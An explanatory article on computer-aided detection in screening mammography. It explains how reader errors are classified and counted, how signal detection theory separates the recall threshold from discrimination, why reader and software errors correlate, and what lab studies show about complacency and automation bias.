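# Computer-aided detection in radiology: missed findings, false alarms and the limits of a second reader

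## How screening images are read and how errors are counted

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks possible lesions on medical images. Radiologists have used it mostly in screening mammography, the X-ray examination of the breasts that many countries regularly offer to women without symptoms. Manufacturers have sold CAD for mammograms since 1998, and programs built on deep learning, in which a large neural network learns from examples, are now replacing the older systems. Both are meant to help radiologists find cancers they would otherwise miss. Whether they do depends on the program and on how the radiologist uses its output.

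### From image to decision

A standard screening examination consists of two images of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one at an angle from the side (the mediolateral oblique view). The reader looks for masses, tiny specks of calcium, tissue that pulls in an unusual direction and differences between the two breasts. Two views help because overlapping normal tissue can hide a lesion or look like one. But 9–38% of breast cancers show up in only one view, according to *Why we still miss breast cancers* (Chotai, Gadwal and colleagues, 2026), and readers often mistake such a finding for normal tissue.

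Calvin Nodine and Harold Kundel, who began studying radiologists' eye movements in the 1970s, divided the reading of an image into an overall impression, a closer look at details and a final decision (van der Gijp, Ravesloot and colleagues, 2017, *How visual search relates to visual diagnostic performance*). The overall impression forms very fast. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* (Wu and Wolfe, 2019) reviews experiments in which radiologists who saw an X-ray for a fifth of a second classified it correctly about 70% of the time. Radiologists who saw mammograms for a quarter of a second did better than chance at guessing which women had an abnormality, but they could not point to where it was.

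Radiologists have to search an image to find a lesion. Their eyes jump from place to place, rest at each for a fraction of a second, and do not cover the whole image. *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* (2025) estimates that radiologists inspect only about half of a mammogram before they call it clear. Much of this is good practice. Wu and Wolfe list looking at less of the image as one sign of growing expertise, because experts learn where lesions hardly ever occur.

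When something catches the reader's attention, the reader examines it, looks for it in the other view and compares it with any earlier examinations. The reader then either returns the woman to routine screening or recalls her for further tests, such as more images, ultrasound or a biopsy. A recall is a request for more information, not a diagnosis. A reader's recall threshold is how suspicious an image must look before the reader recalls the woman, and it can differ between two readers who see exactly the same things.

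### Misses of search and misses of judgement

A reader can miss a visible cancer by not noticing it, or by noticing it and dismissing it. In 1978, Kundel and colleagues tried to separate these cases by tracking the eyes of readers looking for nodules in chest X-rays. They called a miss a search error if the eyes never landed near the nodule, a recognition error if the eyes rested on it for less than 480 milliseconds, and a decision error if they stayed longer. Search errors made up 30% of the misses, recognition errors 25% and decision errors 45%. In search and recognition errors, the lesion apparently never registered, so both are failures of search in a broad sense, while decision errors are failures of judgement.

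Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, repeated the exercise with 17 readers and 80 mammograms, 60 of which contained a cancerous mass. Of all misses, 34% were search errors, 27% recognition errors and 39% decision errors. In some of these misses, the reader had clicked on a harmless spot, which ended the trial before they could find the real mass. Without those trials, the split was 25%, 25% and 50%, the same as Elizabeth Krupinski had reported for mammography experts in 1996. Krupinski's three experts had missed only eight cancers between them, so the agreement is partly luck. The newer experiment recorded more misses, but its conditions were far from those of a clinic, because readers saw only one reduced image per case and three in four cases had cancer.

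Readers can also miss a mass when they are looking in the right area. Wolfe and colleagues found that when a reader's gaze was within two degrees of a mass, it moved to the mass next only about a third of the time. Readers covered at least as much of the image when they missed a mass as when they found one. In an experiment with lung scans, 20 of 24 radiologists failed to report a picture of a gorilla that the experimenters had inserted, although their eyes rested on it for about a third of a second on average.

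Other ways of counting attribute a larger share of misses to failures of search. Chen, Dong and Gale (2014), in *Are abnormalities missed in the PERFORMS self-assessment scheme*, analysed difficult test sets that about 700 British readers reported in each of three rounds. Readers missed 16% of malignant cases, reporting 11.45% as normal and 4.12% as benign. Across radiology as a whole, *Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60–80% of errors to failures to identify an abnormality. These figures conflict less with eye-tracking results than they appear to, because the two methods can classify the same error differently. If a reader's gaze rests on a cancer for a full second and the reader then writes "normal", the miss counts as a decision error in eye-tracking studies but as a perceptual error when judged from the written record.

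Neither rule is likely to show what went on in the reader's mind. The eye-tracking rule uses one cut-off for every lesion, although *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that different abnormalities take different times to recognise. The mix of errors also changes with the type of image. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that in tomosynthesis, a newer form of mammography that produces a stack of thin slices, missed masses were mainly recognition errors, while missed calcifications were evenly split between search and recognition errors. For ordinary mammograms, "about half and half" is a fair summary, though the margin of error is wide.

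CAD marks are aimed at misses of search because they show the reader where to look. Gilbert, Astley and colleagues (2008), in *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, state the aim as drawing the reader's attention to suspicious areas so that the reader can decide whether they are genuinely abnormal. A mark could therefore help the reader find a cancer they had never noticed. A reader who has already studied a spot and dismissed it learns only that an algorithm also picked it out, and algorithms pick out many spots. Gilbert and colleagues set their system to produce an average of 1.5 false marks for masses and 1.0 for calcifications per examination. At that rate, 10,000 examinations carry about 25,000 false marks. The reader has to dismiss these while accepting the few marks that fall on a cancer, so CAD adds a good deal of judgement to the task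 even though it is meant to help with search.

### Counting right and wrong readings

Suppose 10,000 women attend screening and 60 of them have breast cancer. The reader recalls 80% of the women with cancer and clears 90% of the women without it.

| | Cancer | No cancer | All women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 48 | 994 | 1,042 |
| Not recalled | 12 | 8,946 | 8,958 |
| All women | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

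Each of the usual measures is a fraction from this table:

- **Prevalence** is the share of examinations in which cancer is present: 60 of 10,000, or 0.6%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of women with cancer whose examination the reader called positive: 48 of 60, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of women without cancer whose examination the reader called negative: 8,946 of 9,940, or 90%.
- **Recall rate** is the share of all women whom the reader recalls: 1,042 of 10,000, or 10.4%.
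- **Positive predictive value** is the share of positive readings that turn out to be cancer: 48 of 1,042, or 4.6%.

These numbers are realistic for the United States. The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's *Benchmarks for Sensitivity, Specificity, & False Negative Rate for Screening Mammography Exams*, which pools data from American screening registries, reports a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 88.9% for 2007–2013. Sensitivity varied among readers, with a tenth below 80.7% and another tenth above 93.8%. British readers recall fewer women. In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, they recalled 5% of a sample of women without cancer.

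The predictive value of 4.6% is low mostly because few of the women screened have cancer. Women without cancer outnumber women with cancer by 166 to 1, so even a small error rate among women without cancer produces many more false recalls than there are cancers to find. Enriched test sets, which contain a far higher proportion of cancers than screening does, show the effect of prevalence. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, and 15% of the readings were of women with cancer. Average specificity was 64%, much worse than in the table above, yet 705 of the 2,433 positive readings were of women with cancer, a predictive value of 29%. A predictive value from a test set therefore cannot be applied to a clinic.

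Sensitivity and specificity depend on the recall threshold, though they do not depend arithmetically on prevalence. A reader who starts to recall patients on weaker suspicion will find more cancers and raise more false alarms without getting better at telling cancer from other findings. Quoting only one measure hides this trade-off. According to BCSC's *Performance Measures*, 94.3% of American radiologists who read tomosynthesis met the recommended range for sensitivity, but only 71.5% met the range for recall rate.

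### Why misses take years to count

Nobody could fill in the table on the day of screening. Further tests soon show that 48 of the 1,042 recalled women have cancer and 994 do not. The other 8,958 women, whose screens were negative, go home, and nothing yet distinguishes the 12 who have cancer from the rest. Some of these 12 cancers will cause symptoms and be diagnosed before the next screen is due, and doctors call them interval cancers. Others will stay undiagnosed until a later screen. To count misses, researchers have to follow all the women, usually by matching screening records with a cancer registry.

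The sensitivity calculated from the same readings depends on the length of follow-up. The BCSC counts a cancer if a tissue diagnosis follows within one year of the examination. Gilbert and colleagues traced 10,096 British women who were screened in 1996 and due again three years later. They found 315 cancers: 85 detected at the original screen, 7 that appeared as interval cancers within a year, 42 that appeared in the next two years, 96 detected at the 1999 screen, and 85 found later. With one year of follow-up, the original screen found 85 of 92 cancers, a sensitivity of 92%. If all interval cancers up to the next screen are included, it found 85 of 134, or 63%.

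Many of the later cancers were probably too small to see in 1996, or did not yet exist. To find out which ones a reader could have caught, radiologists re-examine the earlier images knowing where the cancer eventually appeared. Park, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings*, did this for 204 women with breast cancer. The earlier mammogram showed nothing in 137 cases and signs too slight to justify a recall in 33, and the reviewers classed the remaining 34 as missed cancers. Knowing where to look makes reviewers more likely to call a cancer visible, and Park and colleagues caution that "missed" does not imply negligence. Even so, well-placed marks would not have enabled readers to catch all 12 of the missed cancers in the table.

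Since follow-up is slow and expensive, many studies instead report the cancer detection rate, which is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened (here 4.8). This rate is available within weeks, but it uses only one cell of the table. If two readers screen the same number of women, one who finds 48 of 60 cancers has the same detection rate as one who finds 48 of 96, even though the second misses half the cancers. If the rate rises after a clinic installs new software, readers may be missing fewer cancers, or more of the women screened may have had cancer.

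The complete table gives only totals, so it does not show which patients' cancers were missed. Suppose the same reader goes through the 10,000 examinations again, this time with CAD. The marks lead her to five cancers she had overlooked, but she searches less carefully where there are no marks and misses five she had found without help. She has again found 48 cancers and missed 12, so her sensitivity is unchanged, but the outcome is different for ten women. Evaluating software that assists a reader therefore means identifying which errors it removes and which it introduces, as well as counting those that remain. To observe such an exchange directly, researchers need readings of the same examinations with and without the software.

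### Where software enters the reading

Older CAD systems searched for image features that engineers had chosen in advance, such as clusters of bright specks, and marked where they found them. AI reading software learns its own features from many examinations (over 170,000 for the program Park and colleagues used) and usually adds a score for how likely cancer is.

In the original arrangement, readers see the CAD marks only after reading the images unaided. Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker (2019), in *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*, describe CAD in this role as a "second pair of eyes". In the study by Gilbert and colleagues, readers first examined the films and recorded any abnormality. They then displayed the marks, re-examined those areas, added any new findings and decided about recall. They were not supposed to dismiss a finding of their own because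 CAD had not marked it. This arrangement protects the reader's own search only if the reader searches as thoroughly as they would without CAD, which is easier to require in a study than on a busy day.

Software can also show its marks from the start. The reader then does not need a second pass over the images, but the marks can influence the reader's initial search, and there is no record of what the reader would have found alone.

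A third option is to use the software as an independent reader. Many European programmes use double reading, in which two people assess each examination because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. A program can replace one of them, but the results then depend heavily on how the two readings are combined. At one of the two British centres in the study by Gilbert and colleagues, a woman was recalled if either reader recommended it. Under that rule, every false alarm from a program becomes a false recall. The other centre sent borderline cases to discussion. This kind of arbitration, in which a third reader or a panel settles a disagreement, can stop a program's false alarms, but it can also overrule the program when it is right. Old CAD was unfit for this role in any case, because it put at least one mark on 64% of normal examinations in the same study.

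In triage, the software scores each examination before anyone looks at it, and the score determines how much human attention the examination gets. A programme might send high-scoring examinations to two readers and low-scoring ones to one reader or none. If no radiologist reads a low-scoring examination, a cancer in it may go undetected without any radiologist having overlooked or misjudged it.

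## What theory predicts when a reader and a machine are combined

Software that assists a reader can change how readily she recalls women for further tests, how well she tells cancer from harmless tissue, or both. Signal detection theory, which describes decisions under uncertainty, separates these two effects. Reliability engineering explains why two imperfect checks so often miss the same cancers, and why a reader may perform differently once a machine is also checking.

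### Threshold and discrimination

Heeger's *Signal Detection Theory* explains the theory with the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour in a scan. The scan produces an internal response in the radiologist, roughly a sense of how suspicious it looks. This response is noisy, so the same healthy scan can seem more suspicious at one glance than at the next. Scans with a tumour produce stronger responses on average, but the distributions of responses to scans with and without tumours overlap. The radiologist reports a tumour whenever the response exceeds a threshold, and because of the overlap, no threshold can catch every tumour without raising false alarms.

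Two equally trained radiologists may set different thresholds because one worries more about missing a cancer and the other about unnecessary surgery. Their discrimination depends on how far apart the two distributions lie compared with how wide they are, which the theory writes as

d′ = separation / spread

Better training or a further test can raise d′. Moving the threshold leaves it unchanged.

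The reader in the 10,000-woman example finds 80% of cancers and has a specificity of 90%. If both distributions are normal curves of equal width, her d′ is 2.12, and it is possible to work out what she would achieve with a stricter or a more lenient threshold:

| Specificity | Sensitivity | Cancers found (of 60) | False recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 68% | 41 | 497 |
| 90% | 80% | 48 | 994 |
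| 85% | 86% | 52 | 1,491 |

Moving from the strict threshold to the middle one finds seven more cancers but adds 497 false recalls. Loosening it further, until it adds another 497 false recalls, finds only four more. Metz (1979), in *Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation*, showed radiologists how moving the threshold produces the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every threshold. All three rows of the table lie on one such curve. The area under it (AUC) is about 0.93, compared with 0.5 for a reader who guesses and 1 for a perfect reader. A reader with a higher d′ has a curve that bows further towards the top left corner, so she finds more cancers at any given rate of false alarms.

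AI reading software involves the same trade-off. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2024 systematic review, pooled results for the commercial program Transpara at different cut-offs. Raising the cut-off score from 3 to 9 reduced the proportion of false positives from 71.8% to 10.8% and increased the proportion of false negatives from 0.02% to 0.12%. The false-negative figures are small because so few women have cancer, but misses increased sixfold.

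### Telling the two apart in data

Discrimination has improved if sensitivity rises and specificity does not fall, and it has worsened if both fall. The result is difficult to interpret when one rises and the other falls, which is common.

Suppose the reader in the example starts using CAD and finds 50 of the 60 cancers instead of 48, while her specificity drops from 90% to 87%. On her old ROC curve, a specificity of 87% corresponds to a sensitivity of 84%, which is also 50 cancers, so she could have had the same result without software by recalling patients on weaker suspicion. A study that counted only cancers would treat the two extra cancers as a benefit of CAD. To show that CAD improved her reading, a study would have to find a point above her old curve.

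That requires an estimate of the curve, and a single pair of sensitivity and specificity values gives only one point on it. Researchers can get more points by asking readers to rate their suspicion on a scale and treating each step as a possible threshold. They can also use the differences between readers. *Saving Women's Lives* (National Academies, 2005) describes a curve on which each point comes from a different radiologist reading the same 20 mammograms. The National Academies recommend ranking two systems by the area under the curve, because a comparison at one threshold leaves out the other thresholds that readers will use in practice.

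Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, adapted this approach to clinical records. Their statistical model let both threshold and accuracy depend on whether the radiologist had used CAD, and the area under the ROC curve was smaller with CAD than without. They calculated the area only over the range of false-positive rates that occurred in practice, which excludes thresholds that no clinic would tolerate. The model also assumed that radiologists working under the same condition were equally accurate and differed only in their thresholds. Radiologists surely differ in skill too, so the model can only approximately separate CAD's effect on threshold from its effect on accuracy.

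A change in d′ also does not identify its cause. This simple form of signal detection theory treats a reading as one judgement of one image, but a reader has to search the image first. If d′ falls after a reader starts using CAD, she may be overlooking more lesions or misjudging more of those she sees.

### Recalling a woman if either reader says so

Suppose that a second reader, as good as the first, examines the same 10,000 women, and the programme recalls a woman if either reader recommends it. Statisticians call this rule "believe the positive". If the readers err independently, both miss a cancer in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of cases, so sensitivity rises from 80% to 96%. A woman without cancer avoids recall only if both readers clear her, so specificity falls from 90% to 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%. The programme finds about 58 cancers instead of 48, but makes 1,889 false recalls instead of 994.

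The second reader adds information as well as making the programme more willing to recall. Recalling a woman if either reader flags her gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 81%. With a threshold lenient enough to give the same specificity, the first reader alone would reach a sensitivity of only 89%. The other 7 percentage points come from new information, because the second reader's noise is independent of the first reader's. Recalling a woman only if both readers flag her gives a sensitivity of 64% and a specificity of 99%. This is also better than one reader could do with a stricter threshold, as she would find only 42% of cancers at that specificity.

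These calculations give an upper benchmark for what a second check of this quality might add. They assume that the two readers err independently, which there are good reasons to doubt when both look at the same image.

### Errors cluster on the hard cases

Imagine that half of all cancers are easy and each reader misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each reader misses 35%. Either reader alone still misses 20% overall. For any particular cancer the two readers err independently, as before. Yet the share of cancers that both miss is now

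½ × 0.05² + ½ × 0.35² = 6.25%

instead of 4%. Almost all of these joint misses are hard cases. When the first reader has missed a cancer, it is probably a hard one, and the chance that the second reader misses it too is 31% instead of 20%. Nobody has influenced anybody. The errors are correlated only because the readers find the same cancers difficult.

This argument comes from software engineering, where designers sometimes have two or more different programs calculate the same result and compare the outputs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* credits Eckhardt and Lee with the first major advance in modelling such systems, the idea that the inputs to a program vary in difficulty. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, conclude that using several programs makes a system more reliable, though it is hard to establish by how much.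 In general, the probability that two checks both fail is the product of their separate failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the difficulty of a case for one check rises and falls with its difficulty for the other. In the example, the covariance is 2.25 percentage points.

Covariance can also be negative. If a machine misses 35% of the cancers that are easy for readers and only 5% of those that are hard for them, its overall miss rate is again 20%, but only 1.75% of cancers are missed by both the reader and the machine. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, conclude that an algorithm that is especially good at detecting the cancers readers find hardest could be very useful even if it did much worse on the others. Improving an algorithm's average score on a test set does not necessarily make it better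 at detecting those hard cancers.

The older systems' misses were far from independent of the readers'. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005), in *Use of computer-aided detection (CAD) tools in screening mammography*, analysed a British trial in which 50 readers examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without CAD. Without CAD, the readers missed 14.0% of the cancers that the software marked correctly and 57.1% of those that it did not. The software marked three quarters of the cancers, so if its misses had been independent of the readers', about 6% of cancers would have been missed by both, rather than the actual 14.3%. Even a reader who accepted every correct mark and kept every finding of her own could only have cut her miss rate from 24.7% to 14.3%.

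For false alarms, overlap between the readers is helpful under the either-reader rule, because the programme recalls a woman only once even if both readers wrongly flag her. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, proved for several families of distributions that correlation on images with cancer lowers the combined ROC curve and correlation on images without cancer raises it. They then measured both correlations on 390 mammographic images from Emory University in Atlanta, using an algorithm from a public competition. The correlation between radiologists and algorithm was 0.40 on images with cancer and 0.09 on the rest, and both results are unfavourable for combining the two. These figures are rough because the radiologists had recorded their assessments on a coarse scale.

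At one setting, the algorithm detected 72% of the cancers and the radiologists 76%. If their errors had been independent, the either-reader rule would have had a sensitivity of 93%, but the overlap in errors that Mastrianni and colleagues report implies about 86%. The same overlap helps in triage, because the radiologist would have missed many of the cancers that the software wrongly clears. With triage, 62% of the cancers would have been found, compared with 55% if errors had been independent.

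Deep learning may have made software err differently from people. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) examined 26 cancers on which the two disagreed. The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the human readers missed. A machine that detects large cancers people overlook would be valuable to a reader. But the study included only disagreements, so it cannot show how often people and AI miss the same cancer.

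### A model of the reader and the machine together

Under the either-reader rule, a machine's finding is enough to recall a woman, but a CAD mark on a cancer has no effect unless the reader accepts it. Strigini and colleagues at City University in London built two models of this second arrangement.

Their "parallel detection" model follows the intended procedure. The reader and the software both look for suspicious features, and detection fails only if both miss the cancer. The reader then classifies whatever either of them has found, without help from the software. Suppose the reader in the example overlooks 6 of the 60 cancers and wrongly dismisses 6 of the 54 she notices, in line with the roughly even split in the eye-tracking studies. If CAD marks three quarters of all cancers, independently of what she overlooks, an average of 1.5 cancers remain unnoticed. She dismisses one in nine of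 the other 58.5, or 6.5, so she misses 8 cancers instead of 12. Even if the software marked every cancer, she would still miss nearly 7.

Strigini and colleagues give three reasons to distrust this model. Its errors of detection are unlikely to be independent, since some cancers are hard for everyone. Noticing and judging may not be separate steps in a reader's mind, which makes their error rates hard to measure. And a reader may judge a feature differently when it carries a mark. Their second model therefore makes no assumption about how she works. It divides cancers by whether the software marked them:

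P(miss) = P(marked) · P(miss | marked) + P(unmarked) · P(miss | unmarked)

P(miss | marked) is the probability that the reader fails to recall a woman whose cancer the software has marked. P(miss | unmarked) is the same probability when the software has not marked the cancer, including when all its marks are in the wrong place. The formula is true by definition, whatever the reader does with the marks. It implies that even if the software marked every cancer, readers would still miss a fraction P(miss | marked) of them.

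The formula can also be applied separately to easy and difficult cancers. Strigini and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic probabilities:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Software fails to mark | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses if marked | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses if unmarked | 18% | 90% |
| Overall miss rate | 14.3% | 60.5% |

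When the two groups are weighted by frequency, the reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. If engineers cut the software's failure rate to a tenth of its present value for only the easy cancers, which are nine times as common, the overall miss rate would fall to 18.7%. The same improvement for only the difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1%. It helps more there because a mark lowers the reader's chance of missing a difficult cancer by 50 percentage points, but an easy one by only 4.

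Strigini and colleagues call this gap between the two conditional miss rates the software's "importance index", but warn that it does not necessarily measure the software's influence on readers. In the British trial, for example, the readers' miss rate was already 43 percentage points higher for unmarked cancers than for marked ones before they saw any marks. With the marks, they missed 12.4% of marked cancers and 59.4% of unmarked ones, neither significantly different from before. Researchers who recorded only the aided readings could easily have attributed the whole gap to the software. To measure the effect of the marks, they need the same readers, or comparable ones, to read the same cancers without the marks.

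### How the machine can change the reader

An engineer who adds a backup pump to a cooling system can usually assume that the first pump will work as before. The corresponding assumption about readers is that their conditional miss rates stay the same when the software is introduced or improved. Strigini and colleagues think this is reasonable for small changes but doubtful for large ones. A reader may learn to rely on the marks and search less carefully, or may come to mistrust them and find them merely distracting.

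The reader may also shift her threshold for recall without noticing. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, in *Computer Aided Detection*, describe how this could happen even to a reader who obeys the rules and never withdraws a recall because a mark is absent. Before she displays the marks, she sees an ambiguous area that she would normally recall. Knowing that more information is coming, she provisionally decides against recall. If the software then marks the area, she changes her mind. If it does not, her decision stands, and she misses a cancer that she would have caught alone.

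Readers have some reason to be reassured when the software marks nothing, but they may easily give this too much weight. Suppose the software marks 45 of the 60 cancers in the example and places at least one mark on 64% of examinations without cancer, the rate that Gilbert and colleagues found. About 6,400 women then have marks, and 45 of them (0.70%) have a marked cancer. About 3,600 women have no marks. If all 15 unmarked cancers are among them, their risk is 0.42%, compared with 0.60% for everyone. The absence of marks therefore shifts the odds more than their presence does, as Alberdi and colleagues suspected, but it lowers the risk by less than a third.

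Experience might correct her, but she has little to learn from. In 10,000 examinations she would encounter 15 unmarked cancers, and she would hear about those she missed only months or years later, if at all. Thousands of other unmarked examinations would turn out to be normal. Alberdi and colleagues point out that readers learn from experience both that the software is fallible and that it is usually right.

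Developers therefore cannot tune the software without considering the reader. Alberdi and colleagues report that Sorkin and Woods used signal detection theory in 1985 to show that the best settings for a machine working alone are not always the best for one that assists a person. With a lower cut-off, the software makes more true marks and more false ones, and the false ones may lead the reader to take all marks less seriously.

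### The same 60 cancers with and without marks

The 10,000-woman example can now include CAD. The numbers are invented, but the software marks 45 of 60 cancers, the same share as in the British trial.

| | Cancers | Found unaided | Found with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 45 | 42 | 44 |
| Unmarked | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| All | 60 | 48 | 48 |

Without CAD, the reader misses 3 of the 45 cancers that the software would mark and 9 of the 15 that it would not. In terms of the formula,

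unaided: 0.75 × 6.7% + 0.25 × 60.0% = 20%

with CAD: 0.75 × 2.2% + 0.25 × 73.3% = 20%

Her sensitivity is 80% in both cases. In the simplest reading of the table, two women are diagnosed earlier because their cancers were marked, and two lose an earlier diagnosis because theirs were not. If her specificity also stayed the same, an ROC curve would not show this exchange either, because her point on the curve would not change.

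The table also shows how little room there was for improvement. The software marks 75% of all cancers but only 3 of the 12 that the reader misses unaided, because their errors are correlated. If she accepted every correct mark and lost none of her own findings, she would find 51 cancers, a sensitivity of 85%. Losing three of the cancers she finds unaided would cancel the benefit.

Whether gains and losses cancel depends on the mix of cases. If the reader's four conditional miss rates stay the same but the software marks 50 of the 60 cancers, she finds about one more cancer with CAD than without it. If the software marks only 40, she finds about one fewer. A test set with an unusual share of unmarked cancers can therefore make the same software and reader look better or worse than they would in a clinic. For this reason, Alberdi and colleagues recommend analysing results by type of case before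 predicting the effect on a screening population.

Suppose, finally, that the reader's specificity falls from 90% to 87% because she accepts some of the false marks. She now recalls 1,292 of the 9,940 women without cancer, about 298 more than before, and still finds 48 cancers. Her positive predictive value drops from 4.6% to 3.6%. If she had instead reached 87% specificity by lowering her threshold along her old curve, she would have found two more cancers. Her d′ falls from 2.12 to 1.97 and her AUC from about 0.93 to 0.92, so a small change in AUC can correspond to hundreds of extra false recalls.

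### False marks when cancer is rare

If each of those 298 false recalls results from one false mark, the reader has wrongly accepted about one in 84 of the 25,000 false marks expected at Gilbert and colleagues' rate. Her specificity drops by 3 percentage points even though she correctly dismisses almost 99% of the false marks.

Lehman and colleagues estimate how many false marks a reader has to dismiss for each extra cancer found with CAD. They assume that CAD raises sensitivity by 20%, which they call the most optimistic view. A radiologist who finds four or five cancers per 1,000 women would then find one more, and the software would place between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks on the 1,000 examinations. If CAD raised sensitivity by only 5%, the same software would produce 8,000 to 16,000 false marks for each extra cancer.

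Low prevalence is the main reason for this ratio. With 25,000 false marks and 45 marked cancers, a reader in the example dismisses more than 550 false marks for every one that falls on a cancer. In an enriched test set of 180 examinations with 60 cancers, the same software would place about 450 false marks and mark 45 cancers, a ratio of 10 to 1. Readers in such a study have good reason to take each mark seriously. In screening, a reader could work for days without seeing a mark on a cancer, but would still have to examine each mark as a possible cancer.

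## Laboratory experiments on how marks change visual search

Software tends to miss the same cancers that readers find difficult, so it is hard to tell from clinical records whether a missing mark causes a reader to miss a cancer. In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses which targets to mark and can compare the results with unaided readings of similar images. Each participant must read hundreds of images, which most radiologists do not have time to do, so psychologists usually recruit students.

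### Complacency and automation bias

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two ways of relying on them too much. Complacency is checking less carefully because the machine is also checking. Automation bias is following the machine's output without checking the evidence oneself, or despite what one's own check shows. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on both, Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Screening fits this description loosely, since a reader has only one kind of task but many examinations to get through.

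Imperfect advice can lead to two kinds of error. A reader makes an error of omission when she fails to act because the machine gave no warning, for example by clearing a woman whose cancer it did not mark. She makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, for example by recalling a woman because of a false mark. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied what happens when a system fails for the first time after working correctly. They treated missing advice as a test of complacency and incorrect advice as a test of automation bias.

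This division is too coarse for image reading. A reader who misses an unmarked cancer may have searched less, which is complacency, or she may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because it had no mark, which is automation bias. Eye tracking can help distinguish the two. A complacent reader should look at less of the image than she would without the software, and should often never look at the cancers she misses. A reader with automation bias should fixate on the cancer before she clears the image. Either pattern is hard to interpret without unaided readings for comparison.

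### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which participants looked for tools among overlapping, semitransparent objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of displays did.

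Some of these misses are keypress errors. A participant who has pressed the "absent" key many times in a row may press it again out of habit. Providing a key for correcting the last answer reduces misses but does not remove the effect. Participants also answer faster when targets are rare, but making them wait before they respond does not remove the effect either.

In Wolfe and Van Wert's model, participants also miss rare targets because they give up the search sooner and demand stronger evidence before accepting any item as a target. Eye tracking supports the first cause, because most misses at low prevalence occurred when participants stopped before their eyes had reached the target. Signal detection analyses support the second, because the threshold for accepting a target moved while d′ stayed the same. The model also predicts fewer false alarms when targets are rare.

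The strength of the effect in radiology is less certain. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted 50 mammograms with cancers into the ordinary workload of a breast screening service over six months, and readers missed more of them than they did in a test with many cancers. Kunar and colleagues also cite studies that found little or no effect of prevalence. In one of these, Gur and colleagues varied how often chest images showed an abnormality and found that the area under the ROC curve hardly changed. But a reader who only raises the threshold for reporting an abnormality stays on the same curve, so this result is compatible with more misses at low prevalence.

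Marks might counteract the effect by drawing a hurried reader's eyes to a place they would have skipped. They might also make it worse, if a reader who already expects to find nothing treats the absence of marks as a reason to move on.

### Correct, absent and misplaced marks

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 novices as they searched for a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. For some participants, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of targets and 10% of distractors. They looked at a smaller share of the display than participants who searched without marks.

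The effect of the marks depended on their purpose. In the first experiment, they showed where a target might be. Detection improved overall, but participants missed unmarked targets more often than people without CAD missed equivalent ones. In the second, the marks were meant to help participants identify the letters, but they did not improve performance. Participants again searched less of the display, yet they did not miss significantly more unmarked targets. Searching less is therefore a sign of complacency that does not always lead to more errors.

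Kunar and colleagues made the task more like breast screening by inserting masses into real mammograms. They trained students to look for one particular spiky cancer in two experiments and for a range of cancerous and benign masses in three others. Correct marks reduced misses. When the software marked nothing, or marked the wrong place, students missed more masses than they did without it. Wrong marks also increased false alarms.

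Students were also more likely to misidentify a mass when it lay outside the mark. A shorter search alone does not easily explain this, since the students were wrong about what the mass was. In the experiments with a range of masses, adding CAD removed the low-prevalence effect, so the marks gave some protection against missing rare targets. But the students relied on the marks enough to repeat the software's errors.

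One explanation is that marks capture attention. A bright outline on a grey image draws the eye even when the reader doesn't want it to, and in earlier experiments marks still drew some attention when participants were told to ignore them. A mark in the wrong place would then waste a moment, and the reader may also stop searching after inspecting it and reaching a decision about it.

### Does the first search become less thorough?

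Marks that appear only after an unaided search cannot distract the reader during it, but knowing that they will appear might make her search less carefully. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, asking 52 novices to look for clusters of tiny calcium specks in synthetic images that imitated the texture of breast tissue. Each participant searched 100 images with CAD and 100 without it, and the experimenters tracked the eye movements of 48 participants.

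Before any marks appeared, participants in the CAD condition covered significantly less of the image than they did when no marks would follow. After seeing the marks, they found significantly more of the marked clusters than they did without CAD, but there was no significant difference for unmarked clusters. Participants therefore showed the behaviour that defines complacency, without a measurable increase in the misses it is supposed to cause.

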